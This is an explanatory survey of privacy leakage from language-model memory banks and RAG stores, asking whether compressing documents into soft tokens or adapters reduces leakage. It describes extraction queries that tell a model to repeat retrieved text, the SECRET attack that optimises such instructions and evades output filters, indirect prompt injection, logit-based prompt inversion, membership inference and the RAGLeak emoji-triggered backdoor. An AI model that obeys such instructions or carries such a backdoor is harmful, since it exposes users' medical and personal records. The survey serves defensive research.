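# Privacy of documents stored in language-model memory, and whether compressing them into learned parameters reduces leakage

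## What is a language-model memory bank, and how can it leak?

A memory bank is a store outside a language model that holds material from documents or conversations for use in later answers. The model is a neural network trained to continue text, and its parameters, the numbers learned in training, ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. Without a memory bank, it would begin every conversation with no trace of the last one. Companies therefore attach memory banks to personal chatbots, search tools for office files, and agents, which are systems where a model plans a task and operates other software. Memory banks can hold intimate information. For example, ChatGPT users can connect their medical records to it, and OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* advises anyone exploring another person's health information to use a separate account or a separate project with its own memory.

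Two designs are common. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an operator loads a collection of documents, and the system fetches the passages that match each question and adds them to the model's input. In agent memory, the system also writes to the store as it works. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the operation of agent memory into three parts: formation, which turns raw conversation into candidate entries; evolution, which merges entries, resolves conflicts and discards what seems useless; and retrieval. The difference between the designs matters for privacy because someone chooses what goes into a document collection, while an agent's memory fills up as people talk. Both designs raise the questions of what an outsider can extract from the store and whether storing something other than text reduces leakage.

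### From upload to answer

Suppose a patient gives an assistant a letter from a psychiatric clinic. The letter is 1,200 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), or roughly two pages. It contains the patient's name, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and the sentence "The patient started lithium in March." The steps that follow are based on *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025), with numbers taken from the default settings of OpenAI's file-search tool.

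The system first cuts the letter into passages. OpenAI's tool makes them 800 tokens long with an overlap of 400, so this letter becomes two passages, tokens 1 to 800 and tokens 401 to 1,200, and its middle third appears in both. An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In this tool, each list has 256 numbers. The embeddings go into a vector database. The system normally stores the text of each passage too, because the embedding is used only to find the passage and the language model needs the words. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found none that discussed protecting this text.

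Weeks later the patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with the tablets. The system embeds the question, scores the stored passages by their similarity to it and keeps the best k. The language model G then produces the answer y = G(q, D), where q is the question and D is the set of chosen passages. OpenAI's tool allows up to 20 passages, which at 800 tokens each comes to 16,000 tokens, enough for a whole two-page letter and much of the patient's other files. The model needs the name of the drug to give a useful answer, but its input also includes the patient's name and the clinic's address, which it doesn't need. The basic mechanism does not separate what the model should use from what it may repeat.

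Bodea and colleagues identify five points on this route where data can leak: the original files, the vector database, the retrieved passages, the answer, and the user's question, which many systems log.

### Six ways to keep the letter

An operator does not have to keep the letter as text.

| Form | What the system stores |
|---|---|
| Raw text | The letter itself, whole or in passages. |
| Summary | A shorter text that a model writes from the letter, such as "on lithium since March for bipolar disorder". |
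| Embedding | One list of numbers per passage, used to find passages similar to a question. |
| Attention cache (KV cache) | The intermediate keys and values that the model computed while processing the letter. Reloading them saves computing them again. |
| Soft tokens | A small number of learned vectors, fed to the model in place of words. |
| Adapter (LoRA) | A small, low-rank set of weight changes made from the letter and added to the frozen model when it answers. |

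A person can open and read the first two, which Hu and colleagues class as token-level memory. They distinguish it from parametric memory, which is stored in a model's own or added parameters, and latent memory, which consists of a model's internal states. Soft tokens and adapters made from a document are parameter memory, meaning learned numbers used in place of the text.

The classification of attention caches is less settled. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) treats them as working memory, a short-lived representation of the current input, while *MemDefrag* (2026) counts them as a form of latent storage. Both descriptions can be right, depending on how long the operator keeps the cache. If it is saved to disk instead of being discarded after the session, it becomes another record of the document, and a privacy policy written for text files may well overlook it. Embeddings usually serve as an index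 to text that is still stored, so a claim that a product "stores only vectors" deserves checking.

### Who might get at it

The weakest adversary can only ask questions. Arzanipour and colleagues describe a typical attack query that combines a phrase on the target topic, which steers the search towards the right passages, with a command to repeat whatever the search returned. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) uses three levels of probe against an agent's memory. The attacker asks outright for the secret, asks what the agent recalls about the user, or poses as a developer who needs a debugging dump.

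Whether any of this exposes the letter depends on who shares the store. A hospital's assistant may search the records of many patients at once. Personal assistants usually keep each user's memory separate, and *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) identifies that isolation as their primary protection. Isolation restricts who may load a memory, whatever form the memory takes. If a stranger's session loads the patient's memory by mistake, storing it as soft tokens gives little protection, because soft tokens are designed to let the model answer questions about what they encode.

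A second adversary plants instructions in a web page, document or tool output that the system will later process, without ever talking to the assistant. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this indirect prompt injection. The attack works because data and instructions reach a language model through the same channel. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe a case in which a malicious user got an agent with privileged access to a Supabase database to read private data and write it back into a ticket. Separating users does not stop this attack, because the hijacked session may be the patient's own, which is authorized to load the letter.

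A thief, such as an employee or someone who finds a database open to the internet, may also copy the store. In January 2025, as Mireshghallah and Li report, researchers at the security company Wiz found such a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories and secret keys. A breach at the chatbot service OmniGPT the next month exposed over 34 million messages. A model's refusals and output filters don't stop a thief, who doesn't have to go through the model. The storage form matters most here, because anyone can read stolen text at once, while getting information out of stolen numbers takes some work. How much work depends partly on whether the thief also has a copy of the model, which would let them load a stolen adapter or cache and ask unlimited questions.

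The last adversary is the provider, which is hard to guard against because it runs the system and ordinarily must be able to load the memory to answer. Documents can be exposed even if its staff aren't malicious. Mireshghallah and Li point out that Google's terms allow human reviewers to read Gemini conversations, and that reviewed conversations are kept even after the user deletes them. They also cite a federal court order of May 2025 that required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. Compressing documents does little to protect them from the provider unless it also discards the originals, which it usually receives in full before compressing them.

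### What leaks

A leak can expose the exact wording of the clinic's letter or the facts in it, and the patient would probably mind more about the facts. An answer that mentions "a mood stabilizer begun in spring" reveals most of what was sensitive in the letter while repeating almost none of its wording. Mireshghallah and Li argue that research has focused too much on wording. Of the 1,322 papers on AI privacy they analysed, published between 2016 and 2025, 48.4% dealt with models reproducing their training data.

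Revealing a document's membership, meaning that it is in the store, can do harm even if none of its content leaks. NIST gives the example of a medical study of a rare disease, where knowing that someone took part reveals their diagnosis. Similarly, knowing that a patient's letter is in a psychiatric clinic's memory bank can reveal that the person sought psychiatric care.

Deleting names from the letter before storing it protects less than it seems to, because the remaining details can still identify a person. A passage that mentions a town, an admission date and an unusual occupation may fit only one resident, and language models make such matching easy. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's research tool finding the name of someone's cat, the kind of detail used to answer password-recovery questions, in a comment in a web page's code.

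### Attacks and their measures

Extraction means getting stored text out, word for word or nearly so. The strict test is whether a sensitive string s from the store appears exactly in the answer y. Researchers often plant a canary, a random secret that could only have come from the store, and report the share of canaries that an attacker recovers verbatim. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* measures extraction this way and compares it with the share of ordinary questions about the user that the agent answers correctly. Both measures are needed because an empty memory leaks nothing but can't help answer those questions. Canaries can miss leaks because a random code is not much like real sensitive information, such as a diagnosis. A summarizer may drop the code as noise and keep the diagnosis, and the test would then show no leakage even though the diagnosis is still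 stored.

A looser test counts an extraction when the similarity between the answer and a stored passage exceeds a threshold. ROUGE, a common choice, measures word overlap. Its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. For example, the letter contains the sentence "The patient started lithium in March." The paraphrase "In March the patient began lithium" shares three of the six words in order and scores 0.5, while the false statement "The patient stopped lithium in March" shares five and scores 0.83. Word overlap is a poor guide to whether facts have leaked, so a low score after compression does not establish that the facts are safe.

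Membership inference means finding out whether a given document is in the store. Arzanipour and colleagues define it as a game in which a challenger flips a coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the store. The adversary sends a question, receives the answer together with the document, and guesses whether the document was in the store. A system is private in this sense if no adversary guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a system's output, limits how often the adversary can succeed. Because the adversary has the document when guessing, a membership attack can succeed even if the system never outputs a sentence from the store. For assistants that rewrite what they keep, *MRMMIA* (2026) tests for a statement instead of a document, checking whether some memory entry fully captures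 it. Membership is hard to infer partly because memory often overlaps with what the model learned in training, so a correct answer may not have come from the store.

Average accuracy is a misleading measure of such attacks. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people, of whom 10 have letters in the store. An attack that correctly flags 60% of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the others makes 6 correct accusations and 99 false ones. A second attack that correctly flags 40% and wrongly flags 0.1% makes 4 correct accusations and about one false one. The first attack has the higher average accuracy when stored and unstored letters are weighted equally (75% versus 70%), but only the second gives the attacker good reason to act on its accusations. Researchers therefore prefer to report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. Many RAG papers instead report the area under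 the curve (AUC), which averages over all false-positive rates and can hide an attack that reliably identifies a few people.

Reconstruction, or inversion, means computing the source text from stored numbers. It mostly concerns the thief and the provider, who hold the numbers, and researchers score it with the same exact-match and overlap measures as extraction. NIST traces the idea, which predates language models, to work by Dinur and Nissim, who recovered individual users' data from linear statistics about a database. Publishing such statistics in place of records had also seemed protective. Later researchers cut the number of queries required from exponential to polynomial.

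### The proposal to compress

The suggestion that learned compression might protect documents comes from Tack, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Online Adaptation of Language Models with a Memory of Amortized Contexts*. Their system uses a trained network to turn each document into a short set of soft tokens, which it stores in a memory bank. They did not design it for privacy, but in a closing paragraph on societal impact they acknowledge the concern about saving users' documents. As future work, they propose that a system could learn to compress documents instead of saving the raw text, as others do, "to prevent the document's privacy leakage". Their experiments, on news articles and Wikipedia, measured answer accuracy, speed, computer memory use and retention of earlier documents, but did not include attacks on the stored tokens.

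The proposal has some intuitive appeal because a thief would find no sentences to read, and a few dozen vectors look too small to hold a long letter verbatim. But the vectors are useful only to the extent that they carry the document's content. In a result the paper reports as a benefit, the system was given the first tenth of a document and predicted the rest with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 10.91 for documents in its memory and 12.71 for documents it had not stored. This doesn't prove leakage, since the two groups may have differed in difficulty, but standard membership attacks use unusually low error as evidence that a document was stored. To test the proposal, researchers would need to store the same documents in each form, attack them all with the same adversary, and compare leakage at equal accuracy on questions from honest users.

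## How much of a private document store can be extracted by asking questions?

A store of raw text leaks heavily, and any compressed memory has to leak less than that. In the most thorough test so far, an attacker who knew nothing about the documents used about 300 queries to copy between 34% and 49% of a store of 1,000 medical conversations, even though the model had been instructed not to disclose them. Research on such attacks began in 2023 with systems designed differently from today's retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

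### Nearest-neighbour models

A nearest-neighbour language model stores private text as a long list of word-by-word records. Each record pairs an embedding of some context, such as "the patient started", with the word that came next in the original. To predict a word, the system finds the records whose contexts lie closest to the current one, turns their distances into probabilities and mixes these with the ordinary model's prediction:

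p(y | x) = λ p_store(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_model(y | x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a candidate for the next word and λ is the weight given to the store. The private text never enters the model's input, so a user can't extract it by asking the model to repeat that input. But at each step, the store raises the probability of the word that came next in the private text.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, measured this leakage using about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron, a common research stand-in for confidential correspondence. They prompted the system with phrases that commonly precede phone numbers, email addresses and web links, and counted the real ones among the 1,000 most promising outputs. The language model GPT-2, which had never seen the emails, produced none. It produced 28 after training on the emails,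 35 with the emails in the store but without training the model on them, and 54 with both.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the store leaks more than the trained model does. The evidence for that is weak, because the store's 35 is not much more than the trained model's 28, and the trained model leaked slightly more when they tried to reconstruct whole passages (620 good reconstructions, against 591 with the store). A safer conclusion is that moving private text out of a model's parameters and into a store did not make it private. The comparison is also relevant to compression, because the trained model held the emails only as parameters and leaked about as much.

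Removing the phone numbers, addresses and links from both the store and the training text reduced the number extracted to zero. Accuracy fell only slightly, with perplexity rising from 16.12 to between 16.38 and 16.83 depending on what replaced them. This defence works for details that follow a searchable pattern, which a diagnosis written in ordinary prose does not. For whole passages, Huang and colleagues could only try mixing in public data, which helped modestly.

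### The two-part query

RAG makes extraction easier because it puts the private passages into the model's input as plain text. The usual attack query combines text that steers the search with an instruction to repeat the retrieved passages. Attackers use the same structure against personal memories stored by assistants.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, tried this on the Enron emails and on 200,000 patient-doctor conversations from a medical website. Their system fetched two items per query. For untargeted attacks, they used random web text as the steering part. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the emails, 250 queries fetched 452 different messages, and 116 of the queries made the model copy at least 20 tokens verbatim. The outputs closely resembled stored emails in 208 distinct cases. In targeted attacks, 250 queries extracted 205 pieces of contact information from the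 emails, and 250 queries to the medical data extracted 148 conversations about chosen diseases.

Nearly half of the untargeted queries worked, an alarming rate, but they extracted only 208 of 500,000 emails. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people configure with their own files. All 25 that they picked at random leaked after at most two queries each. They then sent 100 queries, generated by the GPTs themselves, to a GPT holding a book of 77,000 words and to one holding a collection of 1,569,000 words. They recovered 41% of the book and 3% of the collection, or roughly 32,000 and 47,000 words. These amounts are similar, and the percentages differ mainly because the stores differ in size. A rate measured on a small test store therefore overstates the share that the same number of queries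 would extract from a much larger one, such as a hospital's archive.

More capable models copied more of the retrieved text. Qi, Zhang and colleagues filled a store with Wikipedia articles written too recently for the models to have learned them, and used ROUGE-L, scored out of 100, to measure how closely each answer matched the retrieved text. The score was 80 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, 90 for the 70-billion version and 99 for Qwen1.5 with 72 billion. Scores varied considerably among models of similar size. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 66 points on average, because the attack relies on the same skill that makes an assistant useful. Better preparation of the documents also helped the attacker. Models copied more when the system cut passages at the ends of sentences, and more from one long passage than from eight short ones of the same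 total length.

Zeng and colleagues tested three changes to the search that an operator could make to reduce leakage. Re-ranking the retrieved passages by relevance had almost no effect. Requiring a minimum similarity between query and passage reduced leakage, but strict settings also made ordinary answers worse. The third change was to have a second model summarize each passage, keeping only what was relevant to the query, before the main model saw it. When the summarizer could rephrase freely, this roughly halved the leakage from untargeted sweeps. It did little against targeted attacks, and with the emails it increased the number of leaked personal identifiers. That makes sense, because a summarizer told to keep relevant text will keep phone numbers when the query is about them.

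Qi, Zhang and colleagues focused on the attacker's instruction instead. Models are more likely to follow instructions near the beginning or end of their input, where a user's query normally goes. Reducing this bias and adding safety instructions greatly weakened the attack on open models, although the attackers in those tests did not adapt to their target.

### Does retrieval protect the training data?

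In tests by Zeng and colleagues, RAG also reduced leakage of the model's training data, but it exposed the documents in the store instead. The small open model GPT-Neo had been trained on the Enron emails. Without retrieval, it leaked 245 email addresses in response to 5,000 prompts. With retrieved Wikipedia passages added to each prompt, it leaked 2. When the store held emails from a public mailing list, the model leaked 20 addresses, 65 phone numbers and 66 links from the store.

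Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, repeated the experiment with ten-turn conversations and found a smaller benefit from retrieval. They used three open models of 6 to 12 billion parameters and counted a contact detail as leaked only if it was absent from the model's input at that moment. Retrieval cut leakage by 74–83% if the system discarded each turn before the next, but by only 26–38% if it kept the whole conversation, as most chatbots do. Keeping just one previous turn raised leakage to about the same level as keeping the full history.

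Khaderi and colleagues also replaced the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length. With history cleared, the random text accounted for 91–99.5% of the reduction, so most of the protection came from having other text in the input rather than from what the search had found. Clearing the history after every turn would preserve the benefit, but the assistant could not then follow a conversation. The study used older models without chat training because it needed models whose training data was public.

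### Attacks that learn from what they recover

Random queries are wasteful because they keep fetching the same passages. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, write the attacker's aim over T queries as maximizing

φ(A, D*) − λ φ(A, D \ D*)

where A is everything in the T answers taken together, D* is the set of documents the attacker wants, and D \ D* is the rest of the store. The function φ measures how much of a set the answers cover, and λ sets the penalty for unwanted text. Since A pools all the answers, a passage recovered twice counts once. Each query should therefore land close to some document but away from the ones already in hand.

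*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trying to reach new documents by moving each query as far as possible from everything recovered so far works worse than using random text. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and almost every direction away from the known documents leads to a region with no documents in it. The search then returns the known documents again because they are still the nearest.

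Their own attack, SECRET, does the reverse. It sends random text until a document comes back. A small language model then blends that document with a few elements of an unrelated text, and the result becomes the steering part of the next query. Each new document can be used the same way. In a clinic's store, a letter about lithium would lead to other letters about mood stabilizers, and those would lead to further similar documents. When a group of similar documents yields nothing new, the attack goes back to random text to find another group.

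SECRET also finds its instruction automatically. One language model proposes wordings, another scores whether the target's reply looks like a faithful copy, and the best attempts guide the next round. This took fewer than 16 queries to the target on average in tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused every early attempt, which left nothing to improve on, so the researchers started with a wording that had worked on a weaker model.

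He and colleagues tested four models with two stores, one of emails and one of medical conversations, with and without an instruction not to disclose retrieved text. Each store held 1,000 items and each query fetched 10, so an attacker needed at least 100 queries to see everything. They counted an item as recovered if the copy differed from the original in no more than about a tenth of its characters. The table gives the results for the medical store with the protective instruction.

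| Model | Best earlier attack, about 300 queries | SECRET, 100 queries | SECRET, about 300 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 18.9% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.4% | 29.7% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 28.8% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8% | 29.7% | 49.4% |

The defensive instruction stopped most earlier attacks but barely affected SECRET, which recovered 36.5% from Claude without it and 34.0% with it. The paper's headline claim that other attacks extract nothing from Claude holds only for the defended system, since one of them reached 11.1% on the undefended one. SECRET recovered nothing from the models when they had no document store, so the extracted text came from the documents, not from the models' training.

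Getting the model to comply mattered more than the search strategy. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini refused every plain request to repeat the text. With the optimized instruction and only random steering text, the attack recovered 32.5%. The full search strategy raised this to 54.2%.

All four models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may refuse more reliably. The 2026 benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues also uses older models such as GPT-4o, so these percentages are not estimates for the assistants of late 2026. Attack methods have changed too, and in November 2026 *SNAPRAG* introduced one designed to use fewer resources.

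### What the defences cost

He and colleagues also tested SECRET against defences at each stage of the system. They first set a minimum similarity between query and document, strict enough to remove about half of the relevant documents. SECRET still recovered 24.6% of the store in 100 queries, compared with 25.5–30.4% across the four undefended models. Its queries are derived from real documents, so they score as relevant in the search. An even stricter threshold would block most of the attack but also leave honest users without the passages they need.

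Adding public documents to the store was meant to distract the search. The final recovery rate fell from 44.2% to 33.5% as the mix went from one public document for every five private ones to equal numbers of each. Recovery in the first 100 queries stayed between 21.3% and 23.6%. Once the neighbourhood search had found one private document, it stayed among private documents. The public documents mainly made it harder to find new neighbourhoods later.

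Rewriting the retrieved text before the model sees it is the defense closest to compression. Rephrasing lowered final recovery from 45.5% to 36.7%, and summarizing lowered it to zero. But a language-model judge preferred the summary-based answers to normal ones in only 19.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The extracted text also stayed close in meaning to the originals, with a similarity of 0.911 out of 1. That score, like word overlap, doesn't show which facts survived, but it does mean that zero verbatim recovery can't be treated as zero leakage. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a medical assistant that leaked 97.4% of its passages when undefended. Summarizing reduced the leakage somewhat, but it made the answers noticeably worse and required extra model calls.

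Screening the queries worked poorly. DataSentinel, a detector of malicious instructions, caught the versions of SECRET written for two of the models but missed those written for Claude and DeepSeek. It also flagged 96.1% of a set of complex but harmless prompts, which would make the assistant unusable for anyone who writes detailed requests.

A filter on the output can compare the answer with the retrieved text and block close matches. He et al. bypassed such a filter by having the model return the text in a trivially altered form, which they then reversed. The filter detected nothing, and recovery in 100 queries changed by at most three percentage points. A stricter filter would cause problems for the many honest users who want the system to quote its sources.

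CanaryRAG, a more promising output check, plants canaries (marker strings) in the retrieved passages and watches for them in the output. Because an attacker could tell the model to leave the canaries out, it also monitors a second path that would reveal their suppression. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* finds that answers are about as good with this defence as without it.

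All of these checks test for copied text, but an attacker who wants facts may not need the exact wording. Qi, Sahu and colleagues point out that a query can look like an ordinary request and still produce a summary containing sensitive information. For example, a correct answer to the question of which patients started lithium in March would reveal private information without quoting any record. Only a check on who may retrieve which documents addresses this problem.

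### Confirming that a document is in the store

A membership attack tests whether a document that the attacker already has or can guess is in the store. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) gives patient records, contracts and internal compliance documents as examples of files whose presence alone can reveal confidential information. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker turns the document into a query, scores how well the response fits the document, and concludes that it is present if the score passes a threshold. This works because RAG answers questions better when the relevant document is in the store.

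Early attacks asked the system whether a given passage was in its context, a question that is easy to recognize and refuse. Newer ones ask questions that an ordinary user might ask. *E-MIA* (2026) breaks the document into details that can be checked objectively, turns them into natural-looking questions in four formats, and marks the answers like an exam. For the clinic's letter, the questions might cover the month in which treatment began, the dose and the date of the next appointment. A system without the letter might guess one answer correctly, but it is unlikely to get most of them right. *Five Queries Are Enough* needs only five questions, so a limit on queries per user, which would slow down extraction, offers little protection against this kind of attack.

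Besides the model's own training, other documents in the store can lead an attack to conclude wrongly that a document is present, because they may contain the same facts. The DCMI attack, described by He and colleagues, adjusts its score for the influence of those other documents. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, studied systems that retrieve worked examples to guide the model. Their attacks give the model the opening parts of a text and use its responses to judge whether the text is among the examples. The attacks still worked when the attacker had only a paraphrase of the text.

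A filter that blocks copied text won't stop this leakage, because the answers can be short, correct and entirely in the model's own words. Kulkarni and colleagues found that ensemble prompting, which combines the responses to several prompts so that no single example dominates, substantially reduced the leakage from the stronger of their two attacks, but it requires running the model several times for each answer. Compressing the documents is unlikely to prevent the leakage, because an attack that asks detailed questions about a document should work on any form of storage that lets the model answer them.

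### Recovering hidden input from probabilities

A language model that refuses to repeat its input may still leak it through its output probabilities. Before generating each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the hidden input affects all of these probabilities. Some programming interfaces let customers see some of them.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a cheap way to use them. Just before producing its probabilities, the model holds a hidden state h, a list of D numbers. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row wᵢ for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities p = softmax(Wh). The conversion divides everything by a common total, which cancels when one compares two tokens:

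log pᵢ − log p_V = (wᵢ − w_V) · h

Each comparison is a linear equation in the D unknown entries of h, so about D comparisons are enough to recover h. If the attacker doesn't know W, they can recover h only up to a fixed linear transformation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker needs an estimated 4,600 probabilities per step instead of 100,277.

Nazir and colleagues collected these states over as many as 64 generated tokens and trained a second network to write out the hidden prompt from them. Using more tokens helped because parts of the prompt often become recoverable only later in the answer. In the most favourable case, prompts asking Llama 2 Chat to write code, the method recovered 60% exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. It recovered 13% of a set of conversational prompts exactly. With the newer Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered 22% of code prompts and 5% of conversational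 ones. System messages, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, were much harder to recover. A network trained on one model also worked poorly on others.

The hidden texts in the study were prompts, not pages of retrieved documents, so it does not establish that anyone could read a document store this way. It does show that a model can refuse to reveal a text and still leak information about it. The same reasoning extends to soft tokens and adapters, because they are useful only if they change the model's output probabilities, though the experiments did not include them. Unlike embedding inversion, the attack does not require access to the stored vectors.

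Interface designers can block this attack by removing logit bias, a setting that lets a customer make a chosen token more or less likely. An attacker can calculate a token's original probability by finding how much bias it needs to become the model's first choice. Removing the setting also takes a useful control away from developers. A chat window that shows only text does not offer the setting.

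### Generators tampered with before deployment

The attacks described so far assume that the language model has not been tampered with. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator who downloads a model from a malicious supplier and connects it to private documents. The supplier has trained the model on a mixture of normal examples and poisoned ones, in which the question ends with a particular emoji and the correct response is a scrambled copy of the retrieved text. The model behaves normally unless someone sends it the emoji. The supplier then unscrambles the reply with another language model, which can repair small errors. The supplier does not need access to the store, only the ability to ask the finished system a question.

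Across three models of about 3 billion parameters, triggered queries succeeded (scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L) 91–100% of the time on medical conversations, 58–73% on emails and 86–88% on computer code. Untampered models also succeeded 40–44% of the time on code, because a good answer to a coding question often overlaps with the retrieved code, so tampering explains only part of the rate on code. The tampered models' ordinary answers were almost as good as before, so an operator testing for quality would have little reason for suspicion.

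Output checks that work against ordinary attacks failed against RAGLeak. With one model and the email store, CanaryRAG cut the success rate of a plain two-part query from 58% to 4%, and a similarity filter cut it to zero. None of the three detectors tested lowered RAGLeak's success rate by more than 10 percentage points, because the scrambled text neither resembles the documents nor contains the canaries in readable form. A defender who knew the scrambling rule could reverse it before checking, but a supplier could choose a different one. Retraining the model on clean data, which takes the operator time and computing power, didn't remove the backdoor either, and the success rate on the medical store stayed between 89% and 100%. Chen and colleagues found similar results with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but tested none near the size of the leading commercial models.

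Researchers have warned that a downloaded adapter can carry a backdoor. This matters for parameter memory because an adapter made from a document can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows, and nobody can check the adapter by reading it.

An operator can reduce the risk by using models and adapters only from sources it trusts, though this leaves fewer to choose from. It can also check permissions before the search runs. Even a tampered generator can reveal only what the search retrieves, so if the system retrieves only documents the person asking may already read, an outsider gains very little by using the emoji. This works only if the operator keeps the permissions on every document correct and up to date.

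## What can leak from assistants that remember their users?

Keeping each user's memory separate, as the large providers do, stops one customer from reading another's records. It protects much less against a malicious tool that the user runs, and it doesn't stop an assistant from repeating a true fact to the wrong person. These risks come from how an assistant's memory accumulates information and how the model reads it, both of which work differently in a document store.

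### How the memory fills up

Users rarely choose what an assistant remembers about them. A study led by Abhisek Dash examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries belonging to 65 people in the European Union. According to InternetUA's *Невидиме стеження у чатах* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, ChatGPT wrote 96% of the entries without being asked. About 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% contained psychological observations about the user. Some entries were guesses, as when a user asked for bands similar to Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. The sample is small, but the findings fit earlier research, cited in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), in which ChatGPT users only partly understood what it stores.

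Entries like these keep a fact and drop most of the conversation around it, so an attacker who obtains one has little need for the original wording. They also accumulate, so after a year the assistant's memory of a patient might hold the lithium prescription, a dispute with a landlord and a job application, which the patient mentioned on different days and for different reasons.

A document store fetches only the passages that match a question. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe a simpler arrangement in the leading chat assistants. Judging by system prompts that outsiders have extracted, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually put a fixed set of memories into the model's input at the start of each conversation. If M is the user's set of memories and q is the new question, the input is

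p = [M ‖ q]

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. The lithium entry is then in the input even when the patient asks for help with a cover letter. *Isolated but Exposed* instead lists ChatGPT among the systems that search memory automatically as a conversation proceeds, and the product may do some of both. In either design, private memories share the model's input with web pages and tool results that strangers may have written.

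### One user reading another's records

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, attacked agents that keep one memory for all their users. Such an agent saves each request with its solution, and fetches the k most similar old requests and their solutions as worked examples when a new request arrives. A clinician's question about a patient's treatment therefore stays in the memory and re-enters the model's input whenever any user asks something similar.

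In the MEXTRA attack, the attacker asks specifically for the old requests, because a general command to repeat the input mostly returns the agent's long task instructions. The attacker also asks for them in a form that suits the agent's normal work, because some agents act instead of writing text. An online shopping agent, for example, can only search and click.

The researchers tested a health-records agent and a shopping agent, both running on GPT-4o with 200 stored requests. With 30 attack prompts, they extracted 50 requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. When the prompts lacked the part that adapted the output to the agent's work, they extracted 36 and 6. The full prompts had retrieved only 55 different records in the health agent and 27 in the shopping agent, so nearly every record that reached the model's input leaked. Many prompts retrieved the same records,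 which limited the attack.

The search method made a large difference to how many records could be extracted. The health agent compared requests by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. Switching it to comparing embeddings cut the number extracted from 50 to 20. An attacker who knows the search method can tailor prompts to it. With 50 prompts written for embedding search, the attack retrieved 84 of the shopping agent's records instead of 35, although a sizeable part of those did not appear in the agent's answers.

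Larger memories leaked more records but a smaller share of the total. The health agent leaked 31 of 50 stored requests (62%) with a the smaller memory and 59 of 500 (12%) with the larger one. Fetching more examples per request also increased leakage. In the shopping agent, Llama 3 70B leaked less than GPT-4o, but it completed only 8% of ordinary shopping tasks, compared with about 40% for GPT-4o.

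These agents did not separate users' memories, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and separation defeats the attack. *Isolated but Exposed* reviews how three providers separate them. ChatGPT and Claude tie every memory to the user's account. Mem0, a memory service that developers add to their own agents, stores everyone's memories in one database but labels each with a user, agent, session and application. Every search is limited to records with the right labels, so no prompt can retrieve another user's memories.

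### When someone else gets into the account

Keeping users' memories separate depends on the system correctly identifying who is asking. Anyone who logs in with a stolen password gets the owner's memory, and Mireshghallah and Li report that more than 225,000 OpenAI logins have appeared on dark-web markets.

Software flaws can have the same effect. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported one in September 2026, and *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (InternetUA, 2026) describes another, which researchers at Parameter Labs found the following month. An attacker could create a public ChatGPT conversation containing hidden code and send someone the link. If the recipient opened it while logged in, the code ran in their session, copied their private messages to an outside server and could act in their name. The researchers reported the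 flaw on October 18, and OpenAI rated it critical and had fixed it by October 26. They had tested it only on their own accounts, so their finding doesn't show that anyone's messages were stolen. The report doesn't mention saved memories, but checking which account made the request would not have protected those either, since it came from the victim's own account.

People also expose conversations by accident. Mireshghallah and Li mention more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's assistant, that became public through shared links.

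Some memories are meant to be shared, for example by a family or a company department, and a label for each user does not determine who may see what in them. Researchers have measured leakage from shared memories less. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) assembled ten benchmarks for agent memory, covering privacy, security and performance, and all ten test memory that belongs to a single person.

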